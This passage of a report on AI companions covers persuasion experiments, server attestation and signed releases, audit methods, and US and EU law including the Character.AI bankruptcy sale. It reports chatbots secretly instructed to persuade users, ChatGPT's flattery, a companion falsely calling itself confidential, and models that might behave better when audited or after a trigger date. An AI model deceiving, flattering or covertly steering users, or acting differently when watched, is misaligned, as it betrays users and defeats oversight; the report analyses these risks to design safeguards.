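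The estimate is also hard to apply outside the experiment. Eight weeks is short compared with years of companionship, though weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them warier. But the researchers also paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, which created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

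The effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift produced by a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, parties and perhaps a rival's chatbot, which would weaken the effect further. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few politicians discuss it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues.

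The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. A provider could have the chatbot raise the subject more often, but users would notice, as they did with Grok. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

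Hidden instructions worked better when the researchers also set the topic. In an earlier week, they paid participants to discuss social media with a model secretly instructed to favour it. This moved participants' views by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Users of a companion bring up their own illnesses, quarrels and purchases without being paid to. A provider is therefore likely to influence these private decisions more than political views, as the book experiment also suggests.

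### What nobody has measured about constant listening

No study has measured whether a companion that hears its user's daily life persuades better than one that knows only what the user types. The nearest evidence concerns bodily signals. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data about their heart rate and pupil size. Before learning about the sensing, participants rated these conversations 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for those without the data.

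Across the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The difference is large, but the sample was small. The chatbot with sensing also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which may account for some of the effect. Halfway through each session, the researchers told participants about the sensing, and the sensing chatbot's advantage in the ratings then shrank to 0.33 points. Because the disclosure always came at this point, they could not separate its effect from that of tiredness or practice.

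Constant listening could help a persuader in ways that none of these experiments tested. A companion could wait until its user had just argued with her husband, or appeal to a worry she had mentioned only to a friend. It could also influence people who never speak to it. If Daniel's companion advised him to send Ruth to the wellness service, Ruth would hear the suggestion from a friend she trusts. Researchers testing this would have to follow both of them and get consent from both.

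Having to speak its replies aloud may limit a companion's influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. But when the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, which would take about two minutes to say aloud, longer than most people would let a pendant talk.

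The same research found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. AI can therefore influence what people do with their money as well as what they tell researchers. The donation conversations were also in text, so they do not show how persuasive a spoken companion could be.

### Persuasion on the user's behalf

A persuasive companion could also help its user. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A trusted companion might do this better than an unfamiliar chatbot, because it would know which claim worried its user and could patiently return to it. It could also remind users of their own goals, such as drinking less or calling a parent. On this view, a rule against all influence would remove much of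 what makes a companion useful.

Velez and colleagues warn that survey experiments overstate how much persuasion happens in ordinary life, and this applies to correcting false beliefs as much as to spreading them. However, someone absorbed by a conspiracy theory may bring it up every day, so a companion would have many more chances to discuss it than the chatbot had to discuss basic income.

A companion can also be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study rated 81% of the models' factual claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Newer models may be more reliable, but a companion that corrects its user's beliefs still needs something other than its own confidence to judge what is true. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark for judging how chatbots' default configurations influence people's policy views. Auditors could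 add it to their checks on updates.

For personal goals, the user can set the standard. If Daniel asks his companion to talk him out of having a drink, it can push hard without manipulating him, because he chose the goal and knows what the companion is doing.

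## Private Cloud Compute and signed releases: technical limits on the provider

Users mostly have to trust a provider when it promises not to read their conversations or not to change their companion without asking. Technical limits can reduce the need for trust by making a promise impossible to break, or at least impossible to break in secret. The best-documented example is Private Cloud Compute, the servers that write Apple's Siri Recap summaries. It restricts what Apple can learn about users but leaves Apple free to change the model that answers them. A similar design could also restrict changes to the model, and several of the parts it would need already exist.

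### From the phone to the server and back

A large language model has to read a request in order to answer it, so Apple cannot keep the text encrypted all the way through, as it does with iMessage. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* instead describes servers that can read a request but have no means of keeping it or showing it to Apple's staff. A request goes through five steps:

1. The phone gets single-use credentials, which prove that it may use the service without identifying its owner. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, compares them to arcade coins, because a machine accepts a coin without learning who bought it. A relay that another company operates hides the phone's internet address.
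2. A load balancer that does not know who is asking suggests a few servers. Each server provides an attestation, which is a cryptographic proof, rooted in its hardware, of which software it is running.
3. The phone looks for that software in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. If the log does not list the software, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it.
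5. A server writes the reply and deletes the request. It also replaces the keys to its storage whenever it restarts, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

The attestation and the log both rely on fingerprints, or cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different code, so the phone can compare codes instead of whole programs.

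Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server or record what passes through it. Mortensen points out that removing the login program closes a way in that a rule against logging in would leave open.

In contextual integrity terms, "use this only to answer me, then delete it" is a transmission principle, and Private Cloud Compute enforces it with software. The Echo's wake word was also a software limit, but Amazon could update it without leaving a public trace. Apple has to record each new version of its server software in the public log before any phone will send data to servers running it.

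### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the software recorded in its log so that outsiders can analyze it. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the server software on a Mac with demonstration models and read the source code of some security components. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code with any permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. Ernst & Young has also examined Apple's statement about its controls over setting up the servers (Apple, 2026).

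Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a software version to publish it, so phones may use that version for weeks before any researcher can inspect it.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's phones and computers and confirmed that it follows the published protocol. They also found no sign that replies depended on earlier requests. However, a token documented as "one-time" worked between two and five times, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's source code. Neither fault reveals what users wrote, but both show that running software can differ from its description. Apple responded only by clarifying its documentation.

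Researchers also cannot make a reproducible build of Apple's software, which would mean rebuilding it from source code and confirming that the result has the same fingerprint. They have to study the finished programs instead, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something. As Mortensen notes, some trust in Apple is necessary in any case, because Apple controls the supply chain for the servers and checks them when they arrive.

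### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's Private AI Compute follows the same principles on Google's own AI chips. According to Google, its trusted servers run only attested software, administrators cannot get into that software, and servers check one another before exchanging data. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system but did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that Google also uses.

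Meta built Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages. The system now also runs Incognito Chat, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Incognito Chat, which lets users talk privately with an AI, is the closest any of these systems comes to a companion.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Besides covering code, the log includes fingerprints of the models, the system prompts and the thresholds for "integrity checks". A phone will not connect if the required entries are missing. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the code but keeps the models and prompts private. Outsiders can therefore tell that a prompt has changed, but they cannot read it.

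Two audits found serious faults. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end of the review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. These findings show why audits are needed, especially for smaller companies. A start-up like Friend, with a team of three, could hardly build such a system correctly on its own.

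Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts it does not publish. They recommend open source code and reproducible builds for everything. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that neither Apple nor Meta has fully reproducible builds.

### Companions that work offline

People don't have to trust a server if the companion never uses one. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes a device that hooks over the ear, weighs about 30 grams, and has a camera, a microphone and a speaker. After a wake word, it sends the question to the wearer's phone, where small models transcribe it, write an answer and turn the answer into speech.

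| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay for a typical question on an iPhone 14 | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Battery life while listening for the wake word | About 2 hours |
| Battery life in continuous active use | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Current it draws while listening | 80 to 100 milliamps |
| Current it could afford for a 24-hour day | About 8 milliamps |

The delay is tolerable, and newer phones would probably shorten it. Power is a bigger problem, because the device draws at least ten times too much to last a day. A pendant such as Friend has room for a larger battery, but a companion that listens all day also has to transcribe speech for hours. Tussa and colleagues did not measure how much that would drain the phone's battery. Their app also runs its models only while it is open on the screen, which suits occasional questions better than constant listening.

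Answer quality is another limitation, because the prototype's language model has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. Even Apple, which designs its own chips and models, splits the work between the device and its servers. Dittmar and colleagues found that a Mac proofread text locally but sent it to Private Cloud Compute for a summary, without telling the user or offering a setting to prevent it. For now, an offline companion is practical for people who accept short sessions and simpler answers. Some of the work can still stay on the phone, such as filtering out every voice except the owner's.

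### A private companion can still change

Suppose Daniel's companion runs on servers like Apple's, and nobody at the provider can read what Ruth said about her therapy. If the provider then adds the instruction to promote its wellness service and lists the new version in the log, Daniel's phone accepts that version. The server reads Ruth's remark, recommends the service and deletes everything. The companion has used what she said in confidence to sell something, without breaking any of the privacy guarantees.

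Apple has replaced the models behind Private Cloud Compute. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announces a new generation built with technology from Google's Gemini models. Some of these models run on Google's servers, under the same privacy requirements. Apple says its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. This protects users against Google and intruders, but it does not limit Apple's choice of model.

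Hiding conversations from the provider can make accidental changes harder to catch. OpenAI recognised ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 partly from its internal data. A provider that cannot see any conversations would have to rely on complaints and on tests with simulated users.

If Daniel bought the wellness service through the companion, the provider would also learn from the sale that he, or someone close to him, was probably under strain. Encryption would not prevent this, because the provider would get the information with the payment.

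The provider of an offline companion could also put the same instruction in an app update. The user has more control in this case, because an old version that needs no server keeps working as long as she declines the update. But many phones install updates automatically.

### A design for signed releases

A stronger design would extend the public log to everything the provider can change about the companion's behaviour. For each release, the provider would sign and publish a list of fingerprints for the model weights, system prompt, filters and memory rules. Memory rules determine what the companion stores and when it may mention a stored fact. The list would not cover the memories themselves, which change daily and should stay private.

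In Daniel's case, the provider might log version 8, with the wellness instruction, on 1 March. His phone would detect the entry but keep accepting only version 7 during a notice period of, say, 30 days. During that period, auditors could test version 8, and Daniel would receive a notice explaining the change. On 31 March he could accept version 8 or stay on version 7. His phone would store his memories, and would send them to version 8 only if he accepted it. Meta's system already works partly like this, since its servers keep no history and the phone sends the earlier conversation with every request.

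Every user has to see the same log. Otherwise the provider could list a special version only in the copy that Daniel's phone receives, and all his phone's checks would still succeed. Phones and auditors can guard against this by comparing a fingerprint that summarises the whole log.

A shared log does not guarantee that everyone gets the same version. A provider could openly list a gentle version and a pushy one, then give the pushy one to lonely users. The phone should choose the version by a public rule, such as using the newest one that has completed its notice period. Anonymous requests also help, because a provider that does not know who is asking cannot easily target a particular person.

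The list also has to be complete. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined a private AI service whose attestation left out the model weights, so the attestation could not reveal a change of model. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a service that checks the weights against a signed public record. Settings that a provider can change while a server is running need entries too. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, shows that Apple's current security guide has a chapter on such settings.

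| Part of the design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of code | In use at Apple and Meta |
| Fingerprints of model weights | In use at Meta and Tinfoil |
| Fingerprint of the system prompt | In use at Meta, which keeps the text private |
| Fingerprints of filters | Partly in use: Meta logs the thresholds for its checks |
| Fingerprints of a companion's memory rules | Proposal |
| Device refuses unlisted versions | In use at Apple and Meta |
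| One log for everyone | Partly in use: Apple's log makes deletions detectable; Meta's is a simpler list that Cloudflare keeps |
| Notice period before a version takes effect | Proposal |
| Pinning to a logged version | Proposal for companions; Meta's old versions expire |

The proposals at the bottom of the table mainly need a provider willing to give up the power to change every companion overnight. They need little new cryptography, because a phone that can check whether a version is in the log can also check how long it has been there.

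Pinning also reduces privacy. Anonymous requests hide a user among the other people using the same version, and that group shrinks as people move to newer ones. If Daniel were the last person on version 7, the provider could identify every request to it as his. A few long-lived versions that many people share would protect him better than a free choice among dozens.

### What a fingerprint cannot prove

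A fingerprint identifies a model but doesn't show whether its values are good. Daniel's phone would report a valid fingerprint both for the companion that sells wellness services and for one that never sells anything. A fingerprint also doesn't show how large a change is, because correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt alters the fingerprint as completely as adding a political instruction.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated the gap with a small imitation of Apple's design. They wrote two photo-processing programs and listed both in a log. Across 27 photographs, both programs passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical images. But one also secretly stored about 48 kilobytes of training data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly. When the researchers removed that program from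 the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working.

The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. It also did not include inspecting the programs. A researcher who opened the second program would have a good chance of noticing code that stores data, and Apple publishes its programs partly for this reason. A bias in model weights is harder to find because it consists of numbers spread through a huge file, with no corresponding line of readable code.

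Behaviour can also change while every fingerprint stays the same. When a companion searches for products, a provider that controls the search can push a brand up the results. A model could also have learned to behave differently after a certain date or with a certain kind of user. The log would have to include the data the provider supplies, where practical, and auditors would have to test the companion repeatedly.

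Attestation can at least prove which model an auditor tested. Tinfoil (2026) describes work by the organisation Pour Demain, in which auditors examine a model inside protected hardware and can confirm that it is the right one without receiving a copy of its weights. Running a model of about 744 billion parameters this way, with tools attached for studying its internal activity, added 33% to 38% overhead. A log entry could then link to test results for the exact version that users receive. The fingerprint would stop a provider from submitting a well-behaved model for testing and running another, though by itself it would still not show what values the model has.

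### Catching a change by asking many times

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by asking the same questions before and after a suspected update. Dittmar and colleagues used a simple version of this method during tests from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated selected requests, got the same results, and concluded that Apple had not changed the model.

A companion's recommendations vary from one answer to the next, so an auditor usually has to compare rates. Suppose that a companion recommends a certain brand of running shoe in 10% of its answers, and that an update raises this to 15%. For two versions with rates *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard approximation of the number of queries needed per version is:

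*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the result is about 680 queries per version.

| Change in how often the companion recommends the brand | Queries per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 10% to 15% | About 680 |
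| 10% to 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% to 11% | About 14,700 |

Daniel has no realistic chance of noticing the shift from 10% to 15%. If he asked for advice on shoes 20 times, he would expect to see the brand twice before the update and three times after. Even without any change, he would see it three or more times in about a third of such sets of 20. An auditor can collect 1,360 answers in an afternoon if the provider allows it. Across a million requests, the same shift would produce 50,000 extra recommendations, which could be worth a lot to the brand.

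The provider may not allow the testing an audit requires. Dittmar and colleagues found that one of Apple's access tokens allowed only about 1,000 requests a day. Sending 400 consecutive requests a day triggered another limit, which disabled a token for one to two months. They had to gather tokens from several devices to finish their tests. Such limits protect a service from abuse but also make honest auditing harder.

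If auditors have special access, the provider could recognise them and make the companion behave better during audits. Anonymous requests would help here too, by making an auditor's questions look like anyone else's. Auditors would also need to pose as realistic users, because generic questions wouldn't reveal a companion that promotes a clinic only to frightened cancer patients.

An auditor who checks 100 unaffected brands at the 5% level should expect about five to look suspicious by chance. A stricter threshold that accounts for all 100 tests would require about 1,600 queries per version instead of 680. The auditor also needs answers from before the change, which is another reason to keep old versions available.

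A detected shift in recommendations may have an ordinary cause, such as a brand cutting its prices, and the log helps narrow down the possibilities. If the recommendations changed but the fingerprints did not, the cause is probably outside data or behaviour that was already in the model. If both changed at the same time, the provider should have to explain the update. Combining shift detection with the log would also help Friend owners check the company's pledge, except for the part that depends on the company's intentions.

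### Old versions and urgent fixes

The main objection to pinning is that it preserves harmful behaviour. Some people enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and with a right to pin they could have kept it indefinitely. The people whose delusions or rash plans it encouraged might have been the most eager to keep it. Pinning also preserves security holes. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker could once have reused old versions of Meta's server software, with known weaknesses, for as long as they liked. Meta fixed this by making old versions expire.

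Letting users pin only the components that shape the companion's behaviour answers part of the objection. Meta logs each component separately and gives each its own lifetime: weeks for the operating system and months for models. A provider could therefore replace the operating system every week while keeping the weights, prompt and memory rules of version 7 unchanged. It would still have to pay for servers to run the old model, so guaranteeing a version for a year or two is more realistic than pinning it forever.

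Safety fixes for harmful behaviour in the model itself need a separate channel. These fixes would skip the notice period and reach pinned versions too, but they would appear in the log at once with a stated reason. They could block or replace a dangerous reply, such as one that encourages self-harm, but they could not add recommendations, change how the companion uses memories or give it new opinions. For the most urgent cases, Meta's system already publishes a list of withdrawn components every three hours, and phones will not connect to a server that uses one of them.

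Restricting the channel to blocking is useful but does not settle what counts as safety. Luka's filters of February 2023 only blocked content, and Kuyda defended them as necessary for safety, yet they took away what many users valued most. A provider that decided alone what counts as safety could label any unpopular change a safety fix. Users cannot decide alone either, since a person in crisis may want to keep the behaviour that is harming her. A government might know more about public risks, but it could also use the channel to suppress political views.

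The rule that would have suited Replika probably works here too. Under it, the provider acts at once and answers to an independent reviewer soon afterwards. A safety fix would expire after, say, 14 days unless the reviewer also signed it, and the phone could enforce this just as it refuses unlisted versions. The reviewer would need published criteria and access to the prompts and test results, since a fingerprint alone would not show what the fix does. Security patches are an exception, because publishing their details too early helps attackers. Outsiders would have to trust the provider about them for a while, as they already do during Apple's 90 days.

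Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and a company that pays them may influence them. A user who disagrees with a fix should at least be able to stop the companion from using her memories and take them elsewhere. Ruth could do neither. If Daniel accepted version 8, his phone would disclose what she had told him, even though the signature at every step was valid.

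## Companion laws and the Character.AI sale: consent, notice and loyalty

Signed releases and notice periods protect users only if providers adopt them. A provider that profits from changing its companion at will has little reason to adopt them unless the law requires it. Existing laws mostly govern how a company obtains people's data or how its chatbot behaves. Few deal with a company that changes the chatbot's behaviour after people have confided in it.

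| Law | Data capture | Value changes |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York companion statutes | No | Barely: providers must keep certain safeguards |
| Utah law on mental health chatbots | Partly: it limits selling and sharing | Yes, for adverts that draw on what users say |
| US recording-consent laws | Yes | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | Only if the change puts personal data to a new use |
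| EU AI Act | Hardly | Only if the result is harmful manipulation |
| EU digital content directive, Article 19 | No | Yes, with gaps for devices and subtle changes |

### Companion statutes in the United States

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Davis Polk's legal briefing *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025) explains that New York covers systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The Friend pendant seems to fit. California exempts voice assistants on consumer devices if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses. This exemption probably covers an ordinary Echo, but it is less clear whether it covers Alexa+, which remembers users and lets them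 choose its personality.

New York and California both require providers to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. California requires this disclosure only where a reasonable person could be misled, and requires reminders every three hours for users the provider knows are minors. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a provider that breaks the law. In California, anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

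A provider therefore cannot remove its suicide protocol through an update, which limits how it can change a companion's values. But neither statute restricts what a companion records or requires notice when its behaviour changes. Luka could have removed erotic roleplay overnight without violating either one. Daniel's provider could add its wellness service, as long as the companion still disclosed that it was software.

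Utah's law on mental health chatbots addresses the problem much more directly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, suppliers may not use what a Utah user tells the chatbot to decide whether to show an advert, which product to advertise or how to present it. With some exceptions, they also may not sell or share what users tell it. The law would rule out the imagined update that promotes a clinic to a frightened cancer patient, but only if her companion counted as a mental health chatbot. A pendant sold as a friend might not count, although its owner tells it the same things.

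The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes a chatbot's personalisation, which mainly raises questions of privacy law, from its personality, which mainly raises questions of product liability, consumer protection and the new state statutes. If a provider changes a companion's values and the companion then draws on what a user confided earlier, the change can fall outside both sets of laws, because the provider has collected nothing new and the new behaviour may be lawful by itself.

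Consumer protection law can cover some of these cases because it prohibits deceptive and unfair practices in general. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies in a blog post against exploiting people's relationships with chatbots, though it has since removed the post. State attorneys general can enforce similar rules, but they would have to prove deception or unfairness in each case.

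### Recording laws and the people nearby

US federal law generally lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees, unless they do so to commit a crime or other legal wrong. California and about ten other states require everyone in a private conversation to agree. In those states, Daniel would need Ruth's permission before his companion listened to her.

Even the federal rule might not have allowed Cox's watch to summarise his partner's therapy session, because Cox was not in the conversation and neither participant had agreed. Federal law defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a conversation, so deleting the audio afterwards may be no defence. The café customers would have a weaker claim, since people who talk within earshot of strangers can expect less privacy.

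Recording laws are unusual in protecting bystanders directly, but they cover only the moment of recording. If Ruth agreed to the recording in March, these laws give her no right to reconsider when the provider changes the companion in May. Like the wiretapping claims over Alexa's accidental wakes, they also depend on bystanders finding out about the recording and going to court.

### The GDPR and the Replika decision

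Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. If that basis is consent, the consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Using information about someone's health or sex life generally requires explicit consent or another narrow exception.

A company that relied on consent must ask again before using the data for a new purpose. A company that relied on most other legal bases may reuse the data only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, the relationship between the person and the company, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences and any safeguards. This test resembles an evaluation under contextual integrity.

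The cancer patient talked to her companion for company, and using what she said to promote a clinic to her is hardly compatible with that purpose. The GDPR therefore covers value changes that use old confidences for a new purpose. It does not cover changes that use no personal data, such as an update that makes every companion recommend the same clinic. A provider could also describe its original purpose as "helpful suggestions" and claim that the clinic recommendation is one. Regulators do not accept purposes that vague, but they usually investigate only after a complaint.

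The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so Daniel probably owes Ruth nothing under it. The exemption does not cover the provider, which would struggle to justify processing her health information without her explicit consent. Ruth therefore has stronger rights against a company she has never dealt with than against her friend, but she can use them only if she knows about the recording.

In June 2023, Italy's data protection authority conditionally lifted the order it had issued against Luka that February. In April 2025, however, it fined the company €5 million for breaching the GDPR. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its different uses of data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age check at the time of the order, although it claimed to exclude minors. The age check Luka added later was also deficient. The authority opened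 a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

These findings concern data and children. The authority did not treat the sudden end of erotic roleplay as a breach, and its own order may have helped cause that change. A privacy regulator can therefore push a provider to change a companion's values abruptly without anyone having to consider the people who confided in the earlier version.

### Manipulation and changes after purchase

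Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The chatbot that hid its intent in the book experiment was deceptive, but a poor choice of novel is not significant harm, whereas steering a patient to a worse clinic could be.

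The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. It does not list loneliness or attachment to a companion, the vulnerabilities a provider could exploit most easily. Since August 2026 it has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Daniel already knows his companion is an AI, but he also needs to know who pays for its advice.

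Article 19 of the EU directive on digital content (2019/770) deals with the change itself. A company that supplies a digital service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if all of these conditions hold:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer clearly.
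- If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep.

In the last case, the consumer can leave free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still works as agreed. The directive therefore gives providers an incentive to offer version pinning, although its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of AI companions.

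The directive applied across the EU by February 2023, so a Replika subscriber in France could have argued that Luka owed her advance notice and a refund for the months she had prepaid. An undisclosed wellness promotion would also break Article 19, even if it only slightly affected the service, because the provider must inform users of any change of this kind. But the provider could claim that the companion works as well as before and that Daniel therefore has no right to leave early. Leaving is also a poor remedy for someone attached to the companion.

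Wearables may get less protection. The directive excludes digital services that come with a physical product under the same sales contract. Directive 2019/771 covers those instead, and it has no equivalent of Article 19. A European who bought a pendant with its software included could therefore have fewer rights over updates than a Replika subscriber, though a separate subscription for memory would probably fall under Article 19.

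### The sale of Character.AI

None of these laws was written mainly to govern a companion's change of owner. Character.AI, a platform where people create and chat with characters, became a test case in October 2026, when its company filed for bankruptcy. The platform had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a government filing described in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Its characters do not listen all day, but users have confided in them, and both the chats and control of the characters are for sale.

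Many of the dates below come from the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) and the list of court filings in Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | The company updates its privacy policy while looking for a buyer |
| 12 October | It files for bankruptcy in Delaware |
| 14 October | Attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. notify the court of their concerns |
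| 27 October | The US Trustee, a Justice Department office, asks for a privacy ombudsman |
| 4 November | The court approves the rules for bidding |
| 14 November | The company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as an opening bidder, at $10 million |
| 18 November | The US Trustee appoints the ombudsman, Lucy Thomson |
| Late November | 42 attorneys general object; the judge accepts the opening bid on a condition |
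| 1 December | Auction |
| 2 December | The company announces that Smirks and Pangs has won, with a bid of over $32 million |
| 7–8 December | Scheduled court hearing on the sale |
| About 31 December | Expected completion |

Smirks and Pangs would get the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney would separately pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and explains that the data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This benefits users, because closing the platform would end every relationship on it at once. Many Replika users would have understood that benefit.

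The contract the parties signed in November offered users much less. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract requires a court order transferring the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks, but these lapse when the sale closes. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after closing, and the court order must not impose duties that the buyer has not accepted.

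### What the attorneys general want

The 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., object that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the sale would also include users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company assigned to people it had flagged. The coalition asked the court to reject the proposed terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and attach conditions that protect users.

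Smalley quotes Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who instead expects the old privacy policy to bind the buyer until users agree to a new one. Some might agree in return for an incentive. The contract's wording favours the attorneys general's reading. Either way, users would be safer if the judge wrote the buyer's duty into the order than if they had to rely on a later lawsuit to establish it.

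The parties disagree about the old policy. The attorneys general point to its promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued that its policy already permits the transfer, and the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". The July update matters because US bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal data if the policy in force on the day of filing prohibits it. A company expecting bankruptcy could therefore loosen its policy first. The US Trustee wants Character.AI to show what earlier versions promised and how it told users about the changes.

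The characters had also promised users confidentiality. According to the US Trustee's filing, a chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" when someone asked whether conversations were private. Jones reports that a character posing as a therapist made a similar promise to consumer groups. Under contextual integrity, these promises matter more than a clause about corporate sales because they shaped the terms on which people confided. Lange's principle of commitment calibration would also forbid them, since the company was not prepared to honor them.

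### Minors' data and the models trained on it

Data from 21 million American accounts was for sale, and 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors. The day before the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the minors' chats were part of the sale. Two days after that report, the company announced that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs.

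This meets an important demand, but probably not all of it. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult may still be treated as an adult. The attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors, even if those users are now adults. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. Many people who confided in it at 17 are therefore adults now, and it is unclear from the announcement whether their old chats will move.

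The company has trained its models on users' conversations, and those models are also for sale, so deleting the chats would not be enough. Jones points out that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a model. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. They cited FTC cases in which companies had to destroy algorithms as well as the data behind them, including one about a weight-loss programme for children. Such an order would protect the children whose chats trained a model, but it could end the characters that adult users know.

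### The court's position

On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The court later ordered the appointment. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the ombudsman's task as advising the court independently on how any sale would affect consumers' privacy.

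Character.AI chose an opening bid from Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day, and asked to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge accepted the bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Users could then at least learn who might soon hold what they had confided. The judge had not yet decided whether to allow the sale, or on what terms.

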